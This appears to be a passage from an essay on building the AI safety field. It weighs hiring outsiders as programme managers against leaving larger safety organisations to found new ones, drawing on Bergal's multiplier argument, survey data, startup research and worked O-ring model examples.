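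One of the post's co-authors replied that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week, and that people who don't understand the field tend to make the wrong ones. In his experience, people could take months to learn enough, and some never did. He accepted that larger organisations have narrower roles that need less context. A commenter who ran educational programmes had also struggled with outside hires, and found many of the team's best people by watching which volunteers got things done.

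In a more encouraging case from the interviews for *AI safety is maturing*, an organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The new hire learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. One reader doubted that this would usually work without a lot of individual mentoring.

Both sides could be right, because jobs with the same title can involve very different decisions. A conference manager needs little context to book a venue but a lot to decide which researchers to invite. If the director can check decisions about invitations for a while, the manager can learn without doing much damage. If waiting for an insider would leave the post empty for six months, an outsider who needs three months to learn would be useful sooner.

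### The case for leaving a larger organisation

The shortage of people who can run programmes is part of a broader argument about where strong people should work. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) argues that many of the people now being hired by larger safety organisations, such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding or joining early organisations that build the field. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, on a team that funds courses, fellowships, events and other ways of bringing people into the field. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

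Her main argument is the multiplier effect. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life almost doubles their impact. A programme's multiplier depends on how many people it really brings in, how good they are and how long they stay.

Suppose four people spend a year running a fellowship. It brings in four researchers who would otherwise have done something else, each half as productive at research as an organiser, and they stay for ten years. The field gains the equivalent of 4 × 0.5 × 10 = 20 years of an organiser's research for four years of the organisers' time. If the fellowship brings in only one such person, who stays for three years, the field gains 1.5 years, and the organisers should have done research themselves. A fellowship that trains forty people could have either result, because many of them might have entered the field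 anyway.

Bergal's evidence on this includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Bergal notes that some respondents came through those same organisations, that they knew who was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. The survey also leaves out people who attended a group and then chose another career. It shows that these programmes reach many of the people who end up in the field, but not that those people needed the programmes to get there.

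The personal histories she collected are more specific, though she chose them herself. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, told her that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". The programme gave him time to develop a research plan and introduced him to people who became Apollo's first staff. An earlier personal grant had relieved his worries about money. Kidd joined the team that runs MATS after sending one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme.

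Two senior people at Redwood mostly agreed with Bergal, even though Redwood could lose staff if people followed her advice. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought MATS had been at least competitive with Redwood as a way of producing safety research. But he didn't know how many of the people Bergal had in mind could found an organisation. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wanted researchers to spend more time building the field. That would get some of the benefit without taking them away from their colleagues.

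### What could go wrong with the multiplier?

New people may arrive too late to help. One reader guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as AI systems. Bergal replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, and others replied that much of the field's impact comes from policy and communication. The reader accepted that the objection was much weaker for policy work. The objection still counts against long training courses for researchers because, if it is right, the ten years in the example should be shorter.

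Some people also go on to make AI more powerful. Another reader quoted an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49% were working on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. Someone from MATS said there were eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. These figures are reassuring, but someone with a safety job title may still use a safety technique to make a model easier to sell.

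The largest possible harm comes from earlier efforts to build the field, which a reader suggested had led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and had therefore probably done more harm than good. Bergal answered that anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk as a benefit. She thought a world without that movement would be less prepared for the same dangers. Nobody can test that, but the question matters less for the next fellowship than for the first ones, because AI companies now attract plenty of people without help.

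In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic argued that multipliers are easy to overestimate because new researchers tend to drift towards easier problems that don't matter. The critic thought this had happened at MATS. Another critic pointed out that anyone who just wants the field to grow can join a large organisation, which can absorb many more people. Kidd disagreed and thought a great founder would do more by starting something new. In the fellowship example, these critics would assign each recruit a lower value, perhaps zero. A funder would then learn very little from counting recruits.

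### What does the old employer lose?

Bergal's advice is the strongest argument in AI safety for spreading strong people across teams. But following it takes them away from strong colleagues, which seems to be a drawback if O-ring production applies.

Evidence from ordinary businesses suggests that people matter more when they join early. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, studied about 25,000 American startups in which a member of the first-year team had died prematurely, and compared them with similar startups. They defined founders as the owner, where the records identified one, and the best-paid people present from the start, and early joiners as everyone else on the first-year payroll.

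Losing an early joiner reduced employment and revenue by about 6%, and the gap remained ten years later. Losing a founder also made the business much more likely to close, mostly within a year. But a business that lost someone who had joined in its second year recovered within two or three years. Early joiners mattered relatively more in small teams. Choi and colleagues think early staff carry the routines and unwritten knowledge that make a firm distinctive, which would also explain the trouble at the six-year-old nonprofit with no records.

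The study measures the effect of losing a typical early joiner, so it can't show how much a startup gains from an exceptional one. Most of these startups also had customers, whereas a nonprofit can lose all its income if one funder changes its mind.

We can test Bergal's advice directly with the O-ring model. Suppose a research organisation has a project with four people at 0.9. One leaves for a new nonprofit that also has four jobs, and the research organisation replaces them with someone at 0.8. It loses

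0.9³ × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.073

The nonprofit's other three staff are at 0.7, and the best person it could otherwise have hired is at 0.4. It gains

0.7³ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.17

If the two organisations' work is equally valuable, the move more than doubles what this person adds, even though their new colleagues are weaker. In Kremer's model, the strongest team bids the most because every team chooses from the same candidates. Here, the larger organisation has a much better replacement available than the smaller one does.

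This fits Bergal's claim well, because she is talking about marginal hires, who may be only slightly better than the next applicant. But someone who barely got a research job isn't necessarily good at starting an organisation, as Shlegeris's doubt implies. The move makes sense if they would be much better at the new job than the other people who could do it.

The answer also depends on how good the new colleagues are. If they are at 0.5 instead of 0.7, the nonprofit gains only 0.063, which is less than the research organisation loses.

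Moving together can solve this problem. Suppose the nonprofit has two people at 0.5 and two empty posts, for which it can otherwise find only people at 0.4. One recruit at 0.9 adds 0.05, which is less than the 0.073 their old project loses. Two such recruits add 0.163, which is more than the 0.146 their old projects lose in total if they come from separate ones. So the two should move only if they move together.

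### Finding a co-founder

Incubators try to arrange this kind of move. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program* asks founders to test how well they work with people who have different skills but share their values. Different strengths also help in Freund's model, as long as the founders are similarly talented overall. Eleven organisations came out of Catalyze Impact's winter 2024–25 programme. In Catalyze Impact's own report, which naturally features the pairs that worked, one participant said the programme had helped them and their co-founder succeed faster, and that they had won seed funding within months.

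Shared values may help an organisation survive. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* studied 1,125 American startups and found that those with politically mixed founding teams were more likely to shut down. The real cause may be something related to politics, such as how long the founders had known each other. Still, disagreement about what an organisation is for could be especially damaging in a safety nonprofit, because it can't settle the argument by looking at its profits.

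Matching can require many people to produce one team. In *Learning from matching co-founders*, Patrick describes a group that formed around an idea for supplying human data to alignment researchers. The group used a form to find interested people and an online channel for discussion, and ended up with two potential co-founders.

The founder of a small company that tried to automate safety research wrote about what can happen when too few people cover too many functions. The company wasn't a nonprofit, but it applied for many of the same grants. It raised $125,000, which wouldn't pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for long after computing and contractor bills. The founder split from two co-founders within about four months, and often did the work of an organisation-builder, a research engineer and a cloud engineer alone.

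The research engineering went well, and the system's average score on a benchmark of AI research tasks roughly tripled in a month. But a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it, and Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget, citing a lack of research experience. The founder was burned out by then and stopped.

This looks like an O-ring failure: weak product design and fundraising wasted good engineering. But a complete team might also have failed, because AI companies kept releasing tools that did much of what the product was meant to do. The founder doesn't conclude that everyone needs a co-founder, and wishes they had separated sooner or that they had worked alone from the start. A bad match takes up time that a solo founder could spend on the work.

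The founder also suspected that small grants can do harm by keeping people going without giving them enough to succeed. The O-ring model gives a reason to agree. Suppose two new nonprofits each have four jobs, and a funder can pay for four people at 0.9. Volunteers at 0.4 do the remaining jobs. Paying for two people at each nonprofit produces 0.26 in total, while paying for all four at one produces 0.68. If the funder can pay outsiders to do the finance and legal work for both, each has fewer jobs left to fill, and supporting two becomes less wasteful.
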